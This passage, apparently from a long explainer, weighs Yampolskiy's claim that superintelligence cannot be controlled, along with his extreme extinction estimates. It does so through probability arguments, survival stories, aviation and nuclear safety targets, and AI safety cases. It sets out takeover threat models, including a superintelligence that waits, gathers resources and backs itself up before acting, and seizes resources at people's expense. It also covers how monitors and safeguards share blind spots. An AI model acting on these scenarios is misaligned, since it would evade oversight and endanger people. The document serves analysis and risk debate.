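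But Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible also needs proof. As Yudkowsky pointed out, such a claim covers every design that anyone could ever think of. Without a proof either way, the question remains open. People often prove that a problem is solvable by solving it, as the builders of the first aeroplanes did.

Yudkowsky also said, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a proof of impossibility would have to show one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot copy or modify itself many times while the total chance of its goals changing stays low. The second is that nobody can tie the AI's goals to what its programmers intended with a low total chance of failure. Both conditions concern how likely failure is, so a proof that failure is possible, like the one based on "Disobey!", would not meet either condition.

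Yudkowsky counts humans among the possible minds and notes that some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. These people show that a mind can care about others, but not that a superintelligent one can, or that anyone could build one that does. Their example is also a better reply to people who deny that an AI could be benevolent than to Yampolskiy, because a kind superintelligence could still be uncontrolled.

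Some pessimists about AI do not base their pessimism on a belief that control is impossible. Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity will probably fail, has said he would feel "very relaxed" about solving the problem eventually if there were 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing. He worries about the shortage of time and second chances. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. He adds that such a proof would help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

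Yampolskiy's practical advice doesn't depend on his winning this dispute. An engineer who claims that no bridge could ever cross a certain strait has to prove it, but the authorities can keep a new bridge closed until its builder shows that it will hold. In 2020 Yampolskiy suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI, and he has since called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Such a ban could be sensible even if control is possible, as long as nobody knows how to achieve it. This leaves open how much evidence developers should provide, since nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall.

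In the same paper he recommends research into an alternative made up of many powerful but narrow AI systems, which are easier to control individually and might together act as a general AI. He hopes that this would keep people partly in control, though it would lose some general ability. If the collection turned out to be both superintelligent and safe, it would be the single counterexample that Yudkowsky had in mind.

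### Machines that maintain themselves

*The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen, is based on the work of Ellen's mentor Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist. Yampolskiy asks whether people can control a superintelligence, while Landry and Ellen argue that even an AI with good values could not control its own effects on the world for long enough to keep people alive.

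The argument has five steps:

1. A fully self-sufficient AI would consist of machinery that maintains itself, makes its own replacement parts and keeps learning, without any help from people.
2. Its parts would affect their surroundings in countless ways. Where an effect happened to help parts of the same kind last longer or multiply, those parts would become more common.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. Making computer chips takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, while people need air, water and mild temperatures.
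4. To prevent harmful changes, a controller would have to detect effects, model them and correct them. It could do this for only a small share of them, whereas selection acts on them all.
5. Over time, the machinery would therefore change the planet to suit itself, until people could no longer survive.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material a system is made of. It requires no plan or hostile intention. Suppose two versions of a cooling unit work equally well, but one leaks a gas that slows rust in nearby machines. Factories with the leaking version last longer and make more copies of that unit, so the gas builds up even though no part of the system was designed to spread it.

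Ellen gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite can reproduce. Selection produced this effect in an animal far more capable than the parasite. Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinctions across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years, partly because machines can copy code almost instantly and build new parts in days or months.

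This argument avoids two weaknesses of Yampolskiy's, which depends on a self-contradictory order and treats the lack of a guarantee as failure. Ellen claims that the chance of human extinction approaches certainty in the long run, which is the sort of claim about total probability that Yudkowsky asked for.

The main objection came from a commenter named Mitchell, who accepts that the pressure is real but does not accept that it must always be too strong to resist. Many Hindus in India have long refused to eat beef, although it would be useful to them. A civilisation of machines might similarly keep a rule against damaging the Earth, and protect it with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Whether the rule holds depends on the minds and the world involved, so Mitchell considers the outcome plausible but not logically necessary.

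Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that cows and people need much the same environment. Self-restraint among the machines would have to be almost universal, because a small group that did not restrain itself could keep growing. Multiple safeguards work in aircraft, where engineers know what can go wrong, but learning machinery would keep changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed to handle. Ellen also describes a "fundamental inequality" between the few effects a controller can track and the far greater number that selection acts on.

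That inequality is plausible, but it compares the wrong things, because a controller only needs to keep the conditions people depend on within safe limits, not track every effect. It could measure the gas from the cooling units and remove those that leak, without understanding why leaky units had become common. Ellen says temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because a controller could measure and adjust them locally, whereas the machinery would also need innumerable other conditions that its controls could not keep in check. A controller might miss some of the resulting changes, or notice them only when people fell ill. Even so, Ellen accepts that the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. The essay gives reasons to think possible control is limited, but it doesn't establish how much is necessary.

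Ellen leaves formal reasoning out of the essay, and another reader found the claim that evolution would overwhelm any control "more asserted than proven". Ellen replies by asking critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model, which again shifts the burden of proof to those who doubt an impossibility. Ellen also writes that even if control were impossible only in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

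The argument begins with machinery that can mine, manufacture and repair everything it needs. An AI that depends on people for chips and electricity would not meet that description, and people could still decide which of its parts to replace.

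## From no guarantee of safety to extinction above 99 percent

Yampolskiy is best known for his p(doom), the term AI researchers use for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His is among the highest anyone has given. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists it as 99.99 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the entrepreneur Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The theorems about control contain no such probability, so his estimate must have another source.

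### What he has said

The most extreme figure dates from 2024. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that Yampolskiy put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999 percent, with no time span, which leaves a one in 100 million chance of survival. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, from June of that year, reported Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9 percent within the next hundred years, which leaves a one in 1,000 chance.

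Altchek attributes the 99.9 percent to an interview with Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman says in his introduction that Yampolskiy's number is "99.99 and many more nines percent". But when Fridman asks how likely superintelligence is to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy gives no figure in his answer and compares safety to perpetual motion.

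In later interviews, too, the host often supplies the number. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked whether 99.99 percent was right for extinction within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." In September 2026 the host of The Great Simplification asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his odds of 99 percent. He replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the nines don't correspond to any property of an AI model. He added that if people build general superintelligence, it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

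The figure therefore expresses his view that disaster is practically certain once superintelligence exists, and is not an estimate from data. This explains how the odds of survival he gave could differ by a factor of 100,000 within a few months.

Without the condition "once superintelligence exists", an estimate of 99.99 percent would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that anything saves humanity, including a decision not to build superintelligence. Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that such a decision was very unlikely. But in September 2026 he called it "very promising" that the US president had banned some models, and said that leaders of top AI companies might be open to a pause. If there is at least a 1 percent chance that people never build superintelligence, the probability that it kills everyone can't exceed 99 percent, even if controlling it is impossible.

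### Adding nines

Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that he keeps meeting people who expect doom "for reasons independent of mine", and that each time "another nine has to be added logically" to his probability estimate.

Raising the probability of extinction from 99.99 to 99.999 percent cuts the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A newly discovered danger has that effect only if it has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone on its own. If its chance is 10 percent, the total rises only to 99.991 percent, and it takes 22 such dangers to reach 99.999 percent.

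The dangers also have to be independent. The danger that a superintelligence will release a virus and the danger that it will seize weapons both depend on people building it and failing to control it. If that doesn't happen, both dangers disappear. Two people may also expect the same event for different reasons. The second person's reasons can make the forecast more credible, but they don't add a separate danger.

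### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy derives his conclusion from two premises, that companies will soon build superintelligence and that nobody has any idea how to control it. In September 2026 he expected the companies to reach recursive self-improvement, probably in 2027, with AI systems developing their own successors. The date isn't essential, since he told Fridman he could accept disagreement about whether it will take years or decades.

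He uses an analogy to get from "nobody knows how" to "nobody can". People would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much the AI improves itself and whoever attacks or misuses it. He thinks the chance of building one is as close to zero as the chance of building a perpetual motion machine.

A machine that did work without fuel would create energy from nothing, which the law of conservation of energy forbids even for a day. The theorems about AI rule out only certainty, or a method that works in every case. They don't rule out a system that in fact never makes a fatal mistake, just as many ten-year-olds will live to 80 even though nobody can guarantee that a particular one will.

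A better comparison for Yampolskiy is the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids proposed perpetual motion machines that would run on the heat of the surrounding air. This law is statistical. All the air in a room could gather in the left half by chance, but this is so improbable that engineers can ignore it. Physicists can calculate the probability, which is about 1 in 10^30 at any given moment for only 100 molecules. Control of superintelligence might be "impossible" in the same sense, but nobody has a comparable calculation for it.

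Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero among all policies comes closer to what Yampolskiy needs, because it concerns how rare success is. But it gives no probability of success for the methods developers use.

The lack of a proof that people can control superintelligence is a reason for caution, but it doesn't imply that the chance of failure is 99.99 percent.

### How small risks add up

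Yampolskiy has a better argument than the analogy. He told Fridman that because checking never removes all doubt, a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually run into an error that the checks missed.

If each decision independently has the same probability *p* of a failure that kills everyone, the chance of surviving *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is ten million, that chance is about 0.005 percent. At a billion decisions a second, a system would make those ten million in a hundredth of a second. Over a century it would make about 3 × 10^18, and humanity would have an even chance of surviving only if *p* were about 2 × 10^−19.

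However small the risk *p* from each decision is, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, so Yampolskiy only needs to show that *p* can't be zero.

But the same formula applies to dangers that have nothing to do with AI. If natural disasters had a constant 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, humanity's chance of surviving the next million years would also be about 0.005 percent. Few people would call that yearly risk an emergency. Any constant risk is eventually fatal, but the danger over the next hundred years depends on how large the risk is.

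Yampolskiy's figures imply a very large risk every year. If the risk were constant, a 99.9 percent probability of extinction within a century would require a risk of about 7 percent per year. A probability of 99.999999 percent would require about 17 percent per year, roughly the risk in one round of Russian roulette. No impossibility theorem leads to either rate.

### Mistakes that people survive

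The formula counts only failures that kill everyone, whereas Yampolskiy often speaks of mistakes in general. According to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he told the podcast Triggernometry that an AI would have to make no mistakes at all, because one mistake "could be the last one". The chance of survival depends heavily on what share of mistakes are fatal. Suppose a system makes one mistake per million decisions. If one mistake in a thousand is fatal, the chance of surviving ten million decisions is 99 percent, compared with 0.005 percent if every mistake is fatal.

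Fridman objected that there is "a big leap" between getting a model to do something unintended and destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do. A program that plays tic-tac-toe can only lose a game, but a system that can affect all of humanity can harm all of humanity. This is a good reason to expect the worst possible mistake to become worse as systems become more capable, but it doesn't show that most mistakes will be that severe. A lorry can do far more damage than a bicycle, yet most of its driver's errors do little or no damage.

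People can also learn from mistakes they survive. Yampolskiy doubts that they will, and compares accidents to vaccines. If an accident killed 12 people, he expects that the public would notice that everyone else survived, and developers would carry on.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, examine what would follow if failure were only a matter of time. They imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. Better equipment lets him climb higher before he falls, so he falls further. Similarly, if every AI system eventually fails, and more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, then safety measures that postpone the failure could make it worse. They present this as a challenge and discuss several replies. The argument is awkward for Yampolskiy, who thinks failure is inevitable but still encourages safety research because it gives people more time. He can answer that they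 could use the time to agree on a ban.

### Failures that go together

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Yampolskiy objects to that assumption when others use it to argue for safety, because an intelligent adversary would look for weaknesses. He told Fridman that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while attackers "only need to find one exploit".

He is right about combined safeguards. An AI that searches for an action every safeguard misses may find one, just as the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past two proof checkers. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can therefore greatly underestimate *p*.

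When risks are added up over time, however, correlation can lower the total. Suppose that one AI model in a million would kill everyone at the first opportunity, and that the others never would. If developers pick one of these models without knowing which kind it is, the chance that its first decision is fatal is one in a million. If that decision is harmless, so are the next ten million, because the only risk is in which model the developers picked. The chance of surviving them all is therefore 99.9999 percent.

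Real models fall in between, because new situations can expose flaws that earlier ones didn't. Still, Yampolskiy himself describes the many agents that run on one model as "clones of each other", so counting new models may be more realistic than counting decisions. If companies release 500 models over a century, each with an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 99.3 percent. If the chance is 0.01 percent for each model, the total is 4.9 percent.

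### When the risk changes

The assumption that the risk stays constant matters at least as much. If it changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each year. The result depends on whether the risk falls, and how fast:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Chance over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 percent | 99.4 percent | 100 percent |
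| Starts at 5 percent and halves every five years | 32 percent | 32 percent |
| The same, but never falls below 0.1 percent | 37 percent | 100 percent |
| Starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five years | Over 99 percent | 100 percent |

In the second case the risk falls a little each year, from 5 percent to 4.4, then 3.8 and so on. Over the whole future, the yearly risks add up to only about 39 percentage points. The chance of extinction is lower, at 32 percent, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

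The risk in that case never reaches zero, so nobody can guarantee safety in any year, yet humanity has a 68 percent chance of surviving forever. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't imply that disaster is inevitable. A 32 percent chance of extinction would still be an overwhelming reason to be careful.

### Rising, falling or constant

Yampolskiy replies that the risk from a system that keeps changing never settles at a low level. One version's safe record may be weak evidence about the next, because a system that learns and rewrites itself can acquire new ways to fail. He also told Fridman that AI becomes more capable with ten times the computing power, but a safety organisation given ten times the money doesn't produce ten times the safety. If so, the gap between capability and safety widens, and the risk may rise as in the last row of the table, where the chance of extinction passes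 99 percent after 46 years. Yao similarly claims that optimising a system for capability is "actively hostile to safety".

Yampolskiy thinks that a superintelligence might wait a decade before acting, while it gathered resources and made backups of itself. The danger would grow during that time, so a few years without incident would not show that the risk was falling.

These are good reasons not to count on a risk that halves every five years, particularly while companies compete to release more capable models. But change can also make a system safer, and people can test a new version before they replace the old one. Yampolskiy's reply also addresses whether the risk ever settles at a low level, but the level itself matters more. In the third row, the risk never falls below 0.1 percent per year, so extinction is eventually certain, but the chance of surviving the first century is still 63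 percent.

Yampolskiy would need a constant extinction risk of about 4.5 percent per year or more to get above 99 percent within a century. The risk could stay that high if companies kept building stronger systems without learning to make them safer. But people would also have to tolerate it for a hundred years without finding a remedy or stopping, which is a prediction about human behaviour that doesn't follow from any theorem.

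## The steps between losing control and extinction

For AI to wipe out humanity in the way Yampolskiy expects, four things have to happen. People have to build a superintelligence. They have to fail to control it. It has to act in a way that people can't survive, whether on purpose or as a side effect of something else. And it has to succeed, despite whatever people do to stop it. The chance of extinction by this route is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

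P(extinction) = P(built) × P(uncontrolled, if built) × P(acts against human survival, if uncontrolled) × P(succeeds, if it acts)

The impossibility results bear only on the probability that people fail to control a superintelligence. Even if that probability is 100 percent, extinction also depends on three other steps. If there is a 90 percent chance that people build a superintelligence, an 80 percent chance that it then acts against human survival and an 80 percent chance that it succeeds, the chance of extinction is about 58 percent. For the chance of extinction to exceed 99 percent, those three probabilities, if equal, would each have to be about 99.7 percent. For it to reach 99.999999 percent, the highest figure Yampolskiy has given, each could fall short of 100 percent by only about one in 300 million.

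In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy accepts that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", and adds that nearly all recent research on friendly AI was about "how to put machines in control without causing harm to people". So in his view, many safety researchers were aiming for a future in which people survive without being in control. Later in the paper, he writes that if people don't properly control superintelligence, "the consequences will be disastrous for everyone", but no theorem shows that losing control would lead to disaster.

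The formula also leaves out other routes to extinction. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, not loss of control. Even if Yampolskiy were wrong about control, a superintelligence that obeyed every order could still help someone build a weapon that kills everyone.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end. They reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false. The three philosophers describe four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

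- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** Some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They look a few thousand years ahead. They count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as doom, but not a future in which AI holds political power and people still run their own lives. The loss of control that Yampolskiy's thesis predicts is therefore not doom by their definition.

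AI could reach a technical plateau if intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems may speed up their own development, and that disaster may not require superintelligence. Millions of AIs about as capable as people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons systems. Recent progress also makes a plateau look less likely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to accelerate AI research.

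A ban would require governments to agree that the danger is real, and to hold back even when their rivals could gain by going ahead. It would also have to last for thousands of years. A serious accident might persuade governments, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a safety measure that saves a city from a rogue AI might also prevent the ban that would have saved humanity from the next one. They want safety researchers to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens, though they don't suggest causing one.

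An AI could be aligned in this sense without being benevolent. For example, a system interested only in abstract mathematics might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that promote their interests against those of their competitors, so developers will build systems that take sides in human conflicts. AIs will also compete with people for energy and other resources, and may resist attempts to control them. And if an indifferent system flew off into space, its developers would build another more useful to them.

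The philosopher Rory Svarc objects that conflict need not end in destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals and still coexist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power. People may have no way to deter a superintelligence.

Oversight has to work for as long as dangerous systems exist. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years. AI can help with safety research, but some new capabilities will probably arrive before the safeguards against them. Developers will also keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe.

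Cappelen and colleagues think each of these challenges makes its survival story less likely, but they don't claim that any of them proves a story impossible.

### What the survival stories imply

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming in each case that the earlier ones have already failed. They give the results for several imaginary people with different views:

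| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable given the challenges, and conclude that the risk is significant. But even their pessimist's estimate is far below 99 percent. An estimate that high would require giving each story a chance of only about 0.25 percent. For 99.999999 percent, each would need a chance of about one in 400 million, which is lower than the chance of winning the jackpot in the US lottery Powerball with a single ticket. Even a ban on superintelligence would then have to be almost impossible,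 though US senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed one, according to Axios.

Another critic, Leonard Dung, points out that humanity might survive in some way that isn't on the list, so the method gives an upper limit on the risk. He mentions a world with many superintelligent AIs, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. If each AI has a 20 percent chance of being aligned and there is only one, humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned fifth might secure about a fifth of the resources, which would be plenty for people to live on.

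Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story, but warn that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, or that the aligned ones might be weaker. They doubt that the missing stories change the total much. They argue that if you have listed all the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, it would be odd if she stayed away for some other reason. This argument is less convincing for superintelligence, because we don't have the experience with it that we have with parties.

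### Why an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone

Some people have argued directly that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would almost certainly kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the case in four steps:

1. A system that can solve long and difficult problems has to keep working towards a result despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this on the board. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another way to win.
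2. The result it works towards will probably not be the one its developers wanted. Training rewards behaviour, and can produce goals that only happen to go along with that behaviour. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to junk food.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals. People use resources, and they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. An AI that didn't care about them would therefore have reason to get rid of them. It might also kill them as a side effect, by building so much machinery that the heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable.
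4. It would be able to do so. MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about 200 years of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but they would still soon have technology that nobody could defend against.

MIRI disputes the suggestion that an AI would find it more profitable to trade with people, arguing that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

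MIRI's case concerns what an AI would want and what it could do, so it supports high probabilities for the steps after a loss of control, which the impossibility results don't address. MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, and it doesn't claim that control is impossible. It wants development halted until researchers can align a superintelligence. Its case doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's proofs, but even if they were all correct, he would need something like MIRI's case to get from a loss of control to extinction.

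The weakest step is the one from wanting more resources to killing everyone. Svarc pointed out that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity. An AI that could collect most of the Sun's light would also lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, because the planet receives less than a billionth of that light. It might still want to remove people as potential rivals, but that motive would fade once it was too powerful for them to threaten.

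An AI might accept such a small sacrifice if it cared about people even slightly, but it would have no reason to if it didn't care at all. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether training leaves an AI with some concern for people, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Anyone who gives an extreme probability also has to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The general formula is:

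P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues mainly discuss arguments that a risk is tiny, such as calculations meant to show that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the world. But they note that the same reasoning also lowers extremely high estimates of risk.

Suppose extinction is certain if Yampolskiy's argument is sound. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and humanity would then have even odds of surviving, the probability of extinction is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5 percent. It can't be higher, even if the argument itself seems to justify a higher figure. With the same even odds, a probability of 99.999999 percent would require the chance of a flaw to be no more than one in 50 million.

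Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical research, that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Yampolskiy has particular reason to accept this correction, because he argues that no amount of checking can make a proof certain.

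Adding more arguments for extinction by AI strengthens the case only if they can fail independently, and they tend to share premises, such as the premise that people will build superintelligence.

The correction makes little difference to less extreme estimates. If a sound argument would imply a 90 percent chance of extinction, the same 1 percent chance of a flaw lowers the estimate only to 89.6 percent. The correction matters much more to the strong optimist, whose estimate would rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent.

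### How multiplying can hide a risk

Breaking an event into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

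Estimating the probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can give too low a figure. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent, so the total shrinks with every stage they add. Someone who gives four stages 50 percent each gets 6.25 percent. If she splits each stage in two and again gives every part 50 percent, she gets 0.4 percent, although she has learned nothing new. People also forget that extinction could happen without some of the stages. For example, someone could use an obedient superintelligence to kill everyone.

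Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. Similarly, if AI progress turns out to be much easier than expected, there will be no technical plateau, a ban will be harder to enforce, and researchers will have less time to work on alignment and oversight. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that this happens and makes all four survival stories fail, and that otherwise the strong optimist's figures are right. The risk is then about 5 percent, roughly 500 times the strong optimist's estimate.

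Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each story is, assuming the earlier ones have failed. But it is hard to imagine a world where three safeguards have failed and then judge the fourth as someone living there would.

### What other people estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the estimate that Hubinger gave at the time. The table compares it with figures from Axios and MIRI:

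| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10 to 20% | AI causes human extinction | No period given |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No period given |
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | More than 90% | Human extinction | Without an aggressive policy response soon |

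These figures measure different things. Amodei's may be higher than Hinton's only because it includes very bad outcomes in which not everyone dies. Hubinger's covers a single decade. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade, the total risk over a century would be 65 percent, though he didn't say the risk would stay the same.

MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't intervene, so someone who agreed with it might still give a much lower overall estimate. If there were an even chance that governments intervened, and intervention cut the risk to 10 percent, the overall risk would be 50 percent.

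The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The two medians can't both be right, since a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. These answers are not measurements, and Axios points out that inside an AI lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

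Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished losing control from the deaths that could follow, but gave no probability for either. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects they "will permanently lose control of it". If that happens, he added, "most people could die".

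## Engineering for an acceptable risk instead of certainty

Regulators approve aeroplanes even though nobody can prove that an aeroplane will never crash. They set a limit on how often each kind of failure may happen, and the manufacturer has to show that its design stays within it. The main reply to Yampolskiy is that AI developers could do the same. A proof that control can fail is not an objection to a system whose chance of failure is low enough.

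Yampolskiy has made part of this reply himself, in work with Brcic. They rule out complete guarantees but write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", meaning justified upper limits on the chance of failure. They then ask "how much is enough?" and leave the question open. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, also accepts that complete control of superintelligence is impossible, partly because of Yampolskiy's argument about an order to disobey, but recommends managing the risk and accepting a small error rate.

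### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

In civil aviation, the more harm a failure would do, the less often it may happen. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States, sets limits for large aeroplanes. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they are roughly as follows:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
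|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion |

The last limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

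These limits allow for some crashes. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. If every failure condition were exactly at its limit, each one would have a 6 percent chance of ever occurring, but the fleet would have about six catastrophic failures in total.

With narrow exceptions, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is very improbable. It also treats a calculation that meets the limit as only part of the evidence, because the assumptions and data behind it are uncertain.

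The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the agency arrived at its objectives. Since 1986, one of them has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that people living near a reactor already face from other accidents. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, a reactor should add a yearly risk of at most one in two million.

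### How layers of protection multiply

Engineers can't observe a risk that small directly, so the NRC also uses targets for the reactor itself. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If it does, the containment, a structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping, should fail no more than one time in ten. Together these targets allow one large release in 100,000 years of operation, or about one every 1,000 years in a country with 100 reactors.

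Two layers of protection can be far more reliable together than either is alone. This is encouraging for AI because developers could combine several imperfect safeguards, such as training, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

But the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that its pilots could still steer if one or two failed, but the damage disabled all three, and more than 100 people died in the crash landing.

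Suppose each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion flights. If a burst engine also disables all three once in a million flights, the total rate is about one in a million, 1,000 times higher. Adding a fourth system that runs past the same engine would make almost no difference, but moving one of the three away from the engine could help a great deal.

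The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, loss of power, and errors in design or maintenance. AI safeguards can share causes of failure too. For example, if a developer uses a copy of an AI model to monitor the original, the copy has the same blind spots.

### Safety cases

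Engineers in several industries present this kind of reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, for example that a reactor will release a large amount of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. Engineers then break this into smaller claims, such as one about the core and one about the containment, and support each with evidence such as test results or the service record of similar equipment.

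In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that a company uses internally. The main claim is that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive information. The evidence comes from an exercise in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, deliberately builds models to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems. The results support the main claim only if three further claims are true:

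- The red team has brought out the full ability of the models to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the exercise.
- The developers estimate cautiously how often theft would succeed in real use.

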